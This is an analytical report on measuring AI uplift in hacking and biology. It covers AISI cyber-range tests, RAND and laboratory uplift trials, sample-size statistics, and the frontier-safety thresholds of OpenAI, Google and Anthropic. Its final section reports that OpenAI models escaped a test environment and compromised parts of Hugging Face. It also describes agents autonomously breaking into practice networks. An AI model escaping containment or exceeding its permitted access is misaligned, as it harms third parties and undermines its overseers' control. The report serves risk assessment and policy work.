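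The machines were also not fully hardened. Their patches dated from before September 2026, more than two months before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. AISI had also switched off some Windows protections, including one that isolates login secrets, because they did not work well in the simulation. Real companies may be harder to break into for these reasons, but most also have old equipment and careless users, which Zero Energy left out. They also tend to rely on cloud services, which AISI did not test the models against.

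AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public can do with GPT-6.2 Astra. A criminal would have to get around the safeguards or wait for an unprotected model of similar strength. AISI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months on its cyber tests. Getting around safeguards was sometimes easy in 2025. Two agents refused Lin and colleagues' task, but ARTEMIS, which ran on the same models, never refused.

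Some omissions may make AISI's results understate the danger. AISI thought a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is needed to judge marginal risk. RAND's studies with novices are among the few that try to measure this.

### How fast the length of tasks is growing

AISI has also estimated how fast the tasks that models can complete are getting longer, measured by the time an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, based on growth since late 2024. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts on a separate estimate. It found a doubling every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's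 *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in task length per year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both of AISI's trends, and AISI could not tell whether this was the start of a faster trend. The estimates all show that growth is fast and has sped up, but they differ too much for reliable forecasts. In two years, a one-hour limit would grow to about five and a half hours at the slowest of the four rates and about 34 hours at the fastest.

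Growth in task length is also a poor guide to when models can carry out a whole intrusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, reached 16 minutes on AISI's 80% measure. A 20-hour task is 75 times as long, which is a little over six doublings. At one doubling every 4.7 months, models would have reached that length in early 2028, but Mythos Preview first completed the 20-hour range in April 2026.

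Several differences between the two measurements explain the gap. Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, well short of the 80% success rate used in AISI's task-length estimate. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the estimate also allows only 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Models on The Last Ones could use up to 100 million, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times the estimate's limit. A 20-hour intrusion is also a series of shorter jobs. The steps in The Last Ones average about 38 minutes, so a model that handles half-hour jobs reliably and can recover from its mistakes may get through the whole range.

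### Do established defences still suffice?

On the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC responded with Peter Haigh's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" (quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026) and told organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and patch faster. According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, it also warned that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, although none of its advice is new.

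Other security specialists see more continuity between human and AI attackers. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA considers that AI agents change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics. Many operators of industrial equipment cannot patch within three days, so Patrick Miller, the consultant who wrote the article, advises them to use a long-established defence and reduce what attackers can reach from the internet, since that is the one timeline they control. If the tactics are the same, controls that stop human intruders should also stop AI ones, and organisations mainly need to apply the controls they already know.

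Both sides recommend much the same measures but differ on how much risk remains after an organisation has taken them. Zero Energy gives the NCSC's side some support, because the network had many of the recommended controls and the two Astra models still compromised it in every completed run. AISI also says the models devised new techniques there, which is hard to reconcile with the view that tactics haven't changed. The other side can reply that the network lacked a security team, which is also an established control, and that AISI had switched off some of the standard protections.

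Even if CISA is right about tactics, speed and scale can raise the risk considerably. Suppose a company's defences stop 99% of intrusion attempts. If skilled human attackers are scarce and the company faces ten serious attempts a year, it can expect about one break-in a decade. If AI agents raise that to 200 attempts a year, it can expect two break-ins a year with the same defences, because its low risk also depended on attackers being scarce.

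Speed can also make defences that depend on people less effective. A median-length GPT-6.2 Astra run that started at 6 p.m. on a Friday would finish before 9:30 a.m. on Saturday. A company whose security staff work only office hours would not see the alerts until Monday.

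## Is AI's added contribution harder to show in hacking than in biology?

The tests on the university network and on AISI's ranges compared AI agents with people, but did not measure marginal risk. Having one person attack the same target with and without the model wouldn't measure it either, because the second attempt would benefit from the first. Researchers therefore run uplift trials, which compare a group of people who have the model with a group who don't. They have run such trials on hacking and on the laboratory skills needed to make biological weapons.

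### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, so that the groups are equally able on average. Both groups attempt the same task with the same ordinary tools, but only one also gets the AI model. Assessors then score the results, ideally without knowing which group each person was in. If the group with the model does better by more than chance would explain, the model made the difference.

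The measured uplift from a model depends on what tools the control group, which works without the model, can use. If the control group in a hacking trial had only a web browser, the measured uplift would include everything that Metasploit already offers for free. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who had run uplift trials in biology, hacking and other fields. One pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants, so a control group always has some earlier technology, and uplift is measured against it. Two trials may each report a gain of 20 points and mean different things if one control group had search engines and the other had last year's chatbot.

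Some problems with controlled trials are worse when testing AI than when testing, say, a new drug. People in the control group can open a chatbot on their phones. The developer may change the model while the trial is running. One interviewee who was preparing a hacking study saw the same model begin to refuse many more requests. Researchers also can't recruit criminals, so they use students and professionals, whose motives and patience differ from an attacker's.

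### How many people a trial needs

Some people in any group will succeed through luck, so a small trial can miss a real effect. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect that isn't there and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is. That second figure is the trial's power. If *p* is the share of people who succeed without the model and *q* the share who succeed with it, the number needed is roughly

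*people per group ≈ 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²*

where 7.85 follows from the two conventions.

| Succeed without the model | Succeed with it | Gain | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 20 points | 47 |
| 40% | 60% | 20 points | 95 |
| 75% | 95% | 20 points | 47 |
| 5% | 10% | 5 points | 432 |
| 40% | 45% | 5 points | 1,531 |

There is a statistical reason to think that strong existing tools make AI's contribution harder to detect. Detecting a 20-point gain takes twice as many people when existing tools already bring 40% of them to success as when few would succeed without AI, because results vary most by chance when the odds are near even. In a group of 95 people who each have a 40% chance, the number who succeed can easily fall between 28 and 48.

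A stronger baseline does not always make AI's contribution harder to show. Once baseline success passes 50%, the number of participants required falls again, though there is less left to gain. And if a model multiplies people's chances of success instead of adding a fixed number of percentage points, its effect is harder to detect when the baseline is weak. Detecting a doubling from 5% to 10% takes 432 people per group, compared with 20 for a doubling from 40% to 80%.

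A few runs are enough to show that an AI agent beats the baseline if the agent almost always succeeds and somebody has measured the baseline. If people with ordinary tools succeed 5% of the time, an agent no better than they are has a 1 in 8,000 chance of succeeding in three runs out of three. Even if they succeed 40% of the time, such an agent has less than a 3% chance of succeeding in four runs out of four.

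### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far in a real laboratory. Its 153 volunteers, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received training only in safety and the use of AI, and had to find out for themselves which materials to request and how the equipment worked.

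All participants had internet access, and half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The researchers blocked AI tools on the control group's devices, and only 4 of its 76 members later admitted to using AI occasionally.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

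The secondary results, however, tend to favor AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked across the tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success somewhat or more than doubled it.

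The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect of AI once the tasks proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but far fewer did. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success and a 36% chance of detecting a doubling, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. In its commentary *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, the group that ran the trial, takes the result as giving "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is fair if a large effect means a jump to 40%.

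The cell-growing task had the opposite problem, since more than half of the control group managed it without AI. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. By the formula above, confirming a rise from 55.3% to 68.8% would take about 199 people per group, or about 157 by the more lenient one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used, but their groups had 76 and 77. A strong baseline can therefore make AI's contribution hard to show in biology too.

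### Trials of written plans

Other biology trials test planning, which is much cheaper to test than laboratory work. Anthropic's 2025 trial had groups of 8 to 10 people, who spent up to two days drafting plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte specialists graded the plans. According to Anthropic, the control group averaged 25%, people with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. Dividing by the control group's score gives an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Every participant still had at least one critical failure.

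Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was just below 2.8 times. Anthropic judged that too close to rule out danger and applied stricter protections as a precaution.

Ratios like these depend heavily on the control group. If it had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same plans would have put Opus 4 at 2.86 times, above the lower threshold, and with groups of ten or fewer a three-point difference means very little. With a control group at 25%, even perfect plans would score only 4 times as high, so no model could reach the upper threshold of 5 times on this test. A threshold stated as a ratio becomes harder to cross as ordinary tools improve, and eventually impossible. That would be a serious flaw in a threshold for hacking, where ordinary tools are strong.

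An eight-person laboratory pilot in 2024 and a planning study in 2023 found no uplift, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), but they are mostly of historical interest because they used much weaker models.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with harder material for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders looked for 18 kinds of error that would each ruin the procedure. The twelve people with Mythos Preview made 4.3 such errors on average, significantly fewer than the six in the control group but well above the 1.8 that Anthropic would have counted as notable. Odd results are to be expected with groups this small. People using Claude Opus 4.6, for example, averaged 6.6 errors, more than the 5.6 averaged by people who had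 used the older Opus 4.5 in an earlier round with a longer deadline. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of how Anthropic judged the chemical and biological risks of a later model, urges the company to scale up its tests with people.

AISI reported the largest effect on planning. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recovering a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Carrying out a protocol is a different skill, though, and Hong and colleagues' volunteers did much less well at it. In their trial, the models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and beginners could not tell they were wrong.

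### RAND's hacking trial and its retest

The closest equivalent in hacking is a study that AISI commissioned and RAND ran between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND divided 157 people, some novices and some with technical training, into a group with AI chatbots and a control group without AI. They had eight hours to work through three chains of challenges, each simulating a whole attack. The models dated from about August 2025 and included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

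Almost nobody in either group finished the two harder chains. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Hardly any of these differences were statistically significant. The gains for novices were strongest on the first questions of a chain, so AI seems to have helped people more with getting started than with finishing.

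The lack of statistical significance is weak evidence that the chatbots added nothing. RAND's trial had about 78 people in each group, only some of them novices. Detecting an 18-point gain takes about 55 novices per group if 5% succeed without AI, and about 118 if 40% do. Detecting the 5-point gain among technical participants would take a larger trial than anyone is likely to fund.

RAND also left the models' safeguards on. Half of the people with AI had requests refused, and 40% of that group had to ask again three or more times. The biology trials removed the safeguards, so they measured the most a model could add, while RAND measured what the public version added. An attacker using a model without safeguards would probably have gained more than RAND's volunteers did.

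RAND published this result on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later it published a retest by some of the same researchers, with a very different result. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model type commands and run programs, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The prompts contained no real hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

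| | Biology laboratory trial | RAND trial | RAND retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 157 novices and technical people | An AI agent with light supervision |
| Time allowed or used | 156 hours each | 8 hours each | Under an hour per challenge |
| Total participant time | About 22,600 hours | At most 1,256 hours | – |
| Result on the hardest tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | Almost nobody succeeded in either group | Agent solved all of them |

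The retest had no control group, but the people in the first trial can serve as one. This would normally be a poor substitute for random assignment. Here, though, almost nobody succeeded in the first trial, while the models solved every challenge in the retest, and differences between the two experiments are very unlikely to explain so wide a gap. The time and cost figures are less reliable because one model saved work by finding and using progress that another had left on a target.

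The models in the retest were newer, and they acted on their own instead of advising a person. The retest can't separate the effects of these two changes, but the second may matter more for novices. A person using a chatbot has to understand the advice, type it in, notice when it fails and ask a useful follow-up question. An agent does all of that, so the person's lack of skill is no longer the bottleneck, whereas in biology the person still has to do the laboratory work by hand.

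### Who gains in other hacking studies

In a smaller experiment, participants had a strong conventional tool from the start. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form. All 24 novices and 24 experts used IDA Pro, a professional tool that turns compiled code back into something readable. Each person analysed two programs, with AI features switched on for one of them at random.

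AI raised the rate at which novices understood programs by about 98%, bringing them level with the experts. The experts barely improved, and false suggestions about vulnerabilities sometimes misled them. So AI's contribution to novices still showed even though participants shared a powerful tool, perhaps because novices could not make full use of it without help. But participants could not run the programs or use more advanced conventional tools, so a real expert's baseline is higher than the one in this study.

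Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, reported the reverse pattern. In its three-day contest, which compared 120 AI-assisted teams with 958 human-only ones, AI agents were associated with much better results among experienced teams and worse results among less-skilled teams, according to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). But the teams chose whether to use AI. Keen or well-funded teams may have been more likely to try agents, and weak teams may have turned to them out of desperation. RAND's trial and Basque and colleagues' study used random assignment, so they deserve more weight on who gains from AI.

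One advantage of contests is that researchers can test agents and people on the same new challenges. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compares the two on 17 new challenges from a 24-hour university contest. However, the organisers gave every participant an AI assistant, so the comparison had no group without AI.

### Do strong tools, a moving baseline and defenders hide AI's effect?

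Strong existing tools make AI's contribution harder to show for people who can already use them. The experts with IDA Pro and RAND's technical participants gained little. The tools obscure AI's contribution less for novices. If Metasploit already has an exploit, an agent mainly helps a novice choose it and decide what to do next. Sperisen and colleagues note that an agent can now write exploit code on demand, so the gain is much larger for a known flaw without a public exploit.

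The baseline also moves, partly because AI changes what people can do without the model being tested. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* (2026) examined six years of results from a student hacking competition. New entrants performed at a steady level in the first four years, but the 2026 entrants arrived better prepared than any earlier group. Returning competitors improved about half as fast as they had before AI tools became widespread. A control group of such newcomers would still benefit somewhat from past AI use, even if the researchers took every chatbot away.

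A researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose each year's new model raises a novice's chance of breaking into a certain network, from 5% to 20%, then 35%, then 50%. A trial of ordinary size that compares each model with the one before might find none of the 15-point gains significant, even though they add up to 45 points.

Biology trials go out of date as quickly as hacking trials, because the volunteers use the same general-purpose models, but they take much longer to repeat. Biology is arguably worse off in this respect. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time newer models were out. Updating the result would take another 150 people and another eight weeks. RAND's first trial also went out of date, but its researchers could put new models through the same challenges for $20.

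The hacking evidence has a gap on the effect of defenders. RAND's targets and AISI's ranges were passive, and Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests need defenders who can detect an attack and respond. Such tests cost more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. Defenders would also have AI, and testing whether it cancels the attackers' gain requires four groups, with and without AI on each side. Suppose AI raises attackers' success from 40% to 60% against ordinary defenders and not at all against defenders who have AI. Detecting that difference takes about 189 attackers in each group, or 756 in all, compared with 190 for the simple trial.

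Biology trials also leave out defences. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Companies that make DNA to order may screen orders for dangerous sequences, and Anthropic tests whether its models can design around that screening. In 2025, Opus 4's designs could pass the screening or assemble properly, but never both. A screening program is easier to include in a test than a security team, because the program stays the same for every test while the team can change its response during an attack.

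### What hacking tests can do that laboratory trials can't

On a cyber range, testers can run a whole attack without hurting anyone, then reset the network. In their biology trial, Hong and colleagues had to use a stand-in virus, split the work into separate tasks and simplify some of them, and the trial still did not address many questions about a real attack. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that such studies are hard to do well and can take months to plan and run.

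However, only tests of agents are easy to repeat. A trial with people is as hard to repeat in hacking as in biology, because volunteers who have seen the puzzles can't take part again. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that reviewers ask for results on a newer model as if researchers could simply press a button. In hacking, researchers can now nearly do that, since an agent can stand in for a novice using a chatbot. In biology, they can do it only for written plans. For example, Anthropic ran Mythos Preview alone on its virus protocol five times, and the model averaged 4.0 critical errors, about the same as the biologists who used it.

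Hacking tests can also be unrealistic. One interviewee worried about whether the laboratory environments in a cybersecurity trial resembled the real world closely enough, and added that if they didn't, "who cares about the uplift that's given?" Testers design the practice network themselves, whereas participants who grow cells in a biology trial use the same cells that an attacker would. The hacking trial does cover the whole attack, though on a simplified target, while the biology trial covers part of the work.

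### From helping attackers to severe harm

Whether AI helps an attacker and whether it raises the risk of severe harm are separate questions. Hacking has the stronger evidence on the first, and biology on the second. In hacking, it is now fairly clear that AI helps novices attack undefended practice systems. With an agent, they can do in an hour what they could not do in a day without one. In biology, there is good evidence that models improve written plans, but it is uncertain whether they improve laboratory results.

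Linking AI's contribution to severe harm takes fewer steps in biology than in hacking. Anthropic says one of its main reasons for focusing on biology is the severity of a possible attack, because a virus could spread far beyond its first victims. A single success could be a catastrophe, so a trial that measures the chance of success comes close to measuring what matters. Even so, Anthropic says it is unsure how uplift in a trial translates into the real world, and it relies on a probabilistic model to link the two.

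Most harm from hacking comes from many smaller incidents, such as a hospital locked out of its records or a firm paying a ransom. The total harm depends on how many people attack and how often, which RAND's 18 points don't measure. Some attacks are exceptions because malicious software can spread by itself, as the Morris Worm did.

People can at least count harms that are small and frequent. If a country records 1,000 serious intrusions a year, chance alone would rarely move that number by more than about 60, so a rise to 1,100 would stand out within a year. But if AI doubled the yearly chance of a biological attack from 1% to 2%, the chance of a decade without one would fall only from 90% to 82%, and nobody could detect the change by waiting.

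Records show that attacks have increased but not why. Criminals may have found a new way to collect ransoms, or victims may have started to report more attacks. RAND therefore recommends that AI companies and the specialists who track hackers build a shared database linking misuse of AI to attacks. Making those links is harder because agents can exploit what an earlier intruder left behind, as Sperisen and colleagues observed, so investigators may struggle to tell who did which part of an attack.

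The most severe hacking scenarios, such as an attack on a power grid, are hard to test for a different reason, which is that the people most able to carry them out are already skilled, and a trial would have to measure a small improvement in a low success rate. Confirming that the earlier hypothetical expert's chance of breaking into a hardened bank had risen from 1% to 6% would take about 209 experts per group. At the $2,000 that Lin and colleagues paid each of their professionals for up to ten hours' work, the fees alone would exceed $800,000, and breaking into a hardened bank would take much longer than ten hours.

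Comparing an AI agent with humans costs less when the agent succeeds reliably, because fewer human teams are needed to show a difference. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardened network in all twelve of its runs, but the test had no human baseline. If four human red teams attacked the same network without AI and three failed, the chance of a gap that large between equally capable attackers would be under 1%. Wages for four teams of four people, each working for a week at a penetration tester's average pay, would total about $38,000.

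## Which baseline do AI companies and governments use now?

AI companies wrote their rules on hacking without comparing models to existing hacking tools. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each publish a policy that describes which model capabilities would lead the company to add safeguards or, in some cases, delay development. All three policies are more specific about biology than about hacking.

### A baseline fixed in 2021

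OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI tracks an area only if it could lead to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. There must be a plausible way for AI to cause the harm and a way to test for it, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it today "with existing tools and resources (e.g., available as of 2021)" and without frontier AI.

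A harm also counts as net new if AI changes who could cause it, on what scale or at what cost. Suppose an intelligence agency with hundreds of specialists could have shut down a country's power grid in 2021. The same attack would be net new if AI let a gang of three carry it out. It would also be net new if AI let the agency do it for 10% less money, because OpenAI sets no minimum saving. The test excludes only harm that the same people could have caused with 2021 tools, on the same scale and for the same money.

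OpenAI applies this test when it decides whether to track a whole area, such as hacking. It judges individual models against two thresholds in each area, High and Critical, and only some of these thresholds include a baseline. To reach High in biology, a model must give novices meaningful help "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". For AI research, OpenAI measures a model's effect on its researchers against how they worked in 2024.

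OpenAI's High threshold for hacking doesn't specify a date for its baseline. A model reaches the threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

"Existing" in OpenAI's policy could refer to 2021, to April 2025, when OpenAI published the policy, or to the day of the test. OpenAI first treated a model as High in hacking in February 2026, and it has put later models such as GPT-5.6 Sol at the same level. If "existing" meant the day of the test, the February model would have left no bottleneck for later models to remove, unless safeguards had kept criminals from using the February model. OpenAI's practice fits a fixed baseline better, but the policy doesn't settle which date applies.

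### Would a fuzzer and Metasploit count as High?

A system that combined a fuzzer and Metasploit would not automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, because a person would still have to choose the victim and the route through the network.

Existing tools come closer to meeting the part about discovery and exploitation, since fuzzers automate discovery and Metasploit automates exploitation. But a person normally has to turn a fuzzer's crash into an exploit before Metasploit can use it. If OpenAI means that a model must discover and exploit the same flaw, fuzzers and Metasploit together don't meet that requirement.

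If a scanner replaces the fuzzer, the combination meets the criterion, read literally. The scanner finds machines that lack a patch for a known flaw, and Metasploit supplies an exploit for that flaw. Such flaws are operationally relevant in any ordinary sense, because criminals use them constantly.

OpenAI could reply that these tools removed their bottleneck long ago, so it is no longer an existing one. That is a good reply, but it works only if the baseline includes the older tools. The cyber threshold therefore depends on a baseline, which OpenAI specified for the biology threshold but not for this one.

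The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also calls the High wording vague, but raises the concern that the threshold is too hard to meet, because AI might make human hackers far more productive before it automates anything. For example, the hypothetical expert who went from 40 break-ins a year to 84 with a model's help still did half of the work himself. OpenAI could still count such a model as High, since the two kinds of automation it lists are only examples of removing a bottleneck.

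OpenAI's early warning came from scores on capture-the-flag tests, which are hacking puzzles. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on one such test in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach its High risk level. The scores showed fast progress, but not which bottleneck the models had removed or for whom.

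### The Critical threshold and its halt

A model can reach Critical in hacking in two ways. It can find zero-days "of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them "without human intervention". Or it can devise and carry out new kinds of end-to-end attack on hardened targets when a person gives it only a broad goal. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

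The Critical threshold is absolute, and the older tools fall far short of it. Fuzzers find flaws but don't write exploits, and the 2016 machines worked on tiny programs with weak protections. Human specialists write zero-day exploits for hardened systems, so a Critical model differs from the baseline only in doing this "without human intervention".

That threshold is questionable. A model that needed occasional guidance but let a thousand mediocre hackers write such exploits would not meet the first condition, yet it could be more dangerous than a model that worked alone and rarely succeeded.

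OpenAI also decides how long a halt lasts. When it published the policy, it had not specified a Critical standard, and it expected to update the policy before any model reached that level. The policy requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but OpenAI's leadership decides whether they do.

### Google's and Anthropic's thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has one threshold for hacking. A model reaches it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Google explains in a footnote that "additional" means relative to a baseline without generative AI. The baseline therefore includes fuzzers and Metasploit but not earlier chatbots.

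Google defines its baseline by type of technology instead of by date, so it includes ordinary progress, such as Metasploit modules written since 2021. A tester can reconstruct a 2021 baseline by using 2021 software, but Google's baseline is becoming harder to reconstruct because developers now use generative AI to build ordinary tools. For example, Google's OSS-Fuzz has used language models to write harnesses since 2023, so a tester would have to remove those harnesses before measuring what a fuzzer can do without AI.

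Google's hacking threshold doesn't specify whose uplift counts, although its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refers to attackers with low to medium resources. As in the earlier example of the novice and the expert, the same model could have a large or a small effect depending on which attacker Google means.

Google can keep training a model that reaches the threshold as long as it secures the model's weights against theft, and it accepts security that matches what other companies apply to similar models. It argues that, because of automated defences and social adaptation, the benefits of stricter security would not justify the harm to innovation. Google requires protections against misuse only before it releases a model to outsiders, not for internal use or further development.

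Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has no threshold for hacking. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and automated research. For new weapons, Anthropic compares a model with a world that has "only … the best AI models as of 2023". This baseline is also frozen, but it includes the chatbots of that year.

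Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain situations involving models that can automate AI research, so no hacking result by itself would oblige it to stop, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause the training of models it could not control. Although no rule required it, Anthropic has been cautious about hacking. In June it released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for hacking, which one of its managers called a "deliberately more conservative" release.

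| | Threshold for hacking | Stated baseline | Effect on further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling attacks | None with a date | Continues under stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Writes zero-day exploits for many hardened systems unaided, or devises new attacks on hardened targets from a broad goal | None | Stops until OpenAI specifies safeguards |
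| Google | Gives enough uplift for additional severe harm | Tools without generative AI | Continues if the weights are secure |
| Anthropic | None | None | No rule |

### When rival models become part of the baseline

All three companies also have clauses that take other AI models into account, but these clauses cover safeguards and release and apply only after a company has judged what its own model can do.

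OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Since a halt at the Critical level depends on safeguards, weaker requirements could also shorten it.

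Google considers what other public models can do when it decides whether a release is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few protections, Google considers the marginal risk of its own release probably low. The clause on this does not require Google to stay more protective than its rivals.

Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as the argument that its systems add relatively little to the risks other AI systems unavoidably pose. If it relies on that argument while the industry's overall risk is high, it must explain how it compares with competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, what the benefits are, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must also approve the decision.

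In a hypothetical case, attackers succeed 5% of the time with ordinary tools and 20% of the time with a model from any one of three companies. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds nothing, because attackers could use the other two. But together, the three models have raised attackers' success rate by 15 percentage points. Each model adds all 15 points when measured against a 2021 baseline.

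Whether a company should include rivals' models in its baseline depends on the decision. If it is deciding whether to release one more model, rivals' models belong in the baseline because attackers could use them instead. If governments are deciding whether to stop the whole industry, they would be stopping rivals' models too, so including those models would hide the effect of stopping. Anthropic comes closest to making this distinction, because it also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

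OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the other developer limits a race to the bottom but doesn't prevent one. If a rival's protections rate 3 out of 10 and OpenAI's rate 8, OpenAI could drop to 4. If every company had the same clause, the others could all end up just above the weakest one.

### The 2026 pause

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one.

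| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face incident | Paused some frontier training for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, was Critical, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Described the two-week pause publicly and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that large run |
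| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | Released it as GPT-6 Astra |

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on OpenAI's latest models intended for release. Some smaller-scale training and evaluation continued while the largest run was on hold. Many Astra research jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when the large run restarted.

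Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI reported great expense and delays to its research, and its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The pause was far from a general halt, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might call for such a pause.

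The Critical threshold probably did not cause the two-week pause. According to OpenAI's September account, the pause followed the Hugging Face incident and was meant to secure its training systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) lists the pause together with the work OpenAI paused because of Astra's hacking ability, and Fortune quotes the company as saying that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI was responding to both the incident and Astra's hacking ability, so the episode is a poor test of whether a capability threshold alone would make a company stop.

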